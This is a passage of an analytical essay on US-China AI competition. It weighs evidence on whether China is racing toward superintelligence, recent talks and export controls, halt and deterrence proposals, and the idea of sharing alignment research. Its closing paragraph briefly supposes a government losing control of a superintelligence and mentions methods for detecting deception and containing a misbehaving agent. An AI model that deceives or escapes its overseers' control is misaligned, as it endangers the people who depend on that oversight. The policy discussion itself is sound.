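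The evidence for the contrary reading starts with the companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a beginning and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge the other side, citing an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. According to the Hudson Institute, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called the shortage of advanced chips a major constraint on their ambitions. Moonshot's purchases suggest that at least one company is willing to put considerable effort into getting around the shortage.

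China's restraint could also result from its shortage of computing power. With a ninth of America's computing power, China has good reason to concentrate on factories and robots, whatever it would do with more. Import controls would make sense for a government that expected a long race and wanted its own chip industry before the decisive stage. Companies that trail the leader gain customers by giving models away, but might stop if they took the lead.

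There is quite good evidence that China has no crash programme, but poor evidence about what it would do if it had the chips or thought the United States was about to win. The absence of an all-out Chinese effort in 2026 doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's prediction of one, because he expects it to come later. But it does weaken the argument that the United States has to start a national project now because China already has one.

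### Talks, and the offers nobody has made

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on at least one limit on AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. Both actions are consistent with China's government taking some AI risks seriously, but neither required China to slow its AI development or let anyone inspect a data centre.

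By the second half of 2026 much of the contact was about trade and copying, and the July talks included the argument over distillation. In September Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower development, but President Trump played down the calls and, at the United Nations, rejected international control. Chinese leaders therefore heard about slowing down mainly from the heads of American companies, who can't bind the United States to a treaty. These events don't show whether Beijing would agree to a halt if Washington offered one.

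It also became harder for Beijing to see American policy as restrained. In October, Rendall and colleagues cited looser export controls, which had allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, as a sign that Washington wasn't consistently racing either. A month later, Washington was closing off China's remaining routes to American chips, which Nanos and colleagues describe as the start of an "Intelligence War". The tighter controls may well lengthen the American lead, as Amodei hopes, but they also give Chinese officials who weren't racing in October more reason to consider racing.

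Supporters of a halt would welcome a China that isn't racing, but the halt Barnett and Scher propose also requires Beijing to accept inspections and close down research for decades. Chinese officials who think of AI as an industrial technology may see little reason to accept such limits, just as they see little reason to race. MAIM has a related problem, because a government that doesn't expect superintelligence to threaten its survival won't risk a war to prevent it. Both strategies depend on Beijing taking superintelligence more seriously than it appears to, and if it did, it might choose to race.

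Rendall and colleagues suggest a way to cooperate that requires much less trust. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. No country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so either government could share alignment research without waiting for a treaty or inspectors. Some of that research would also make the rival's models more useful, which limits how much a government in the lead would want to share. The American government could reasonably begin with methods for detecting deception or containing a misbehaving agent, while keeping its chip controls.
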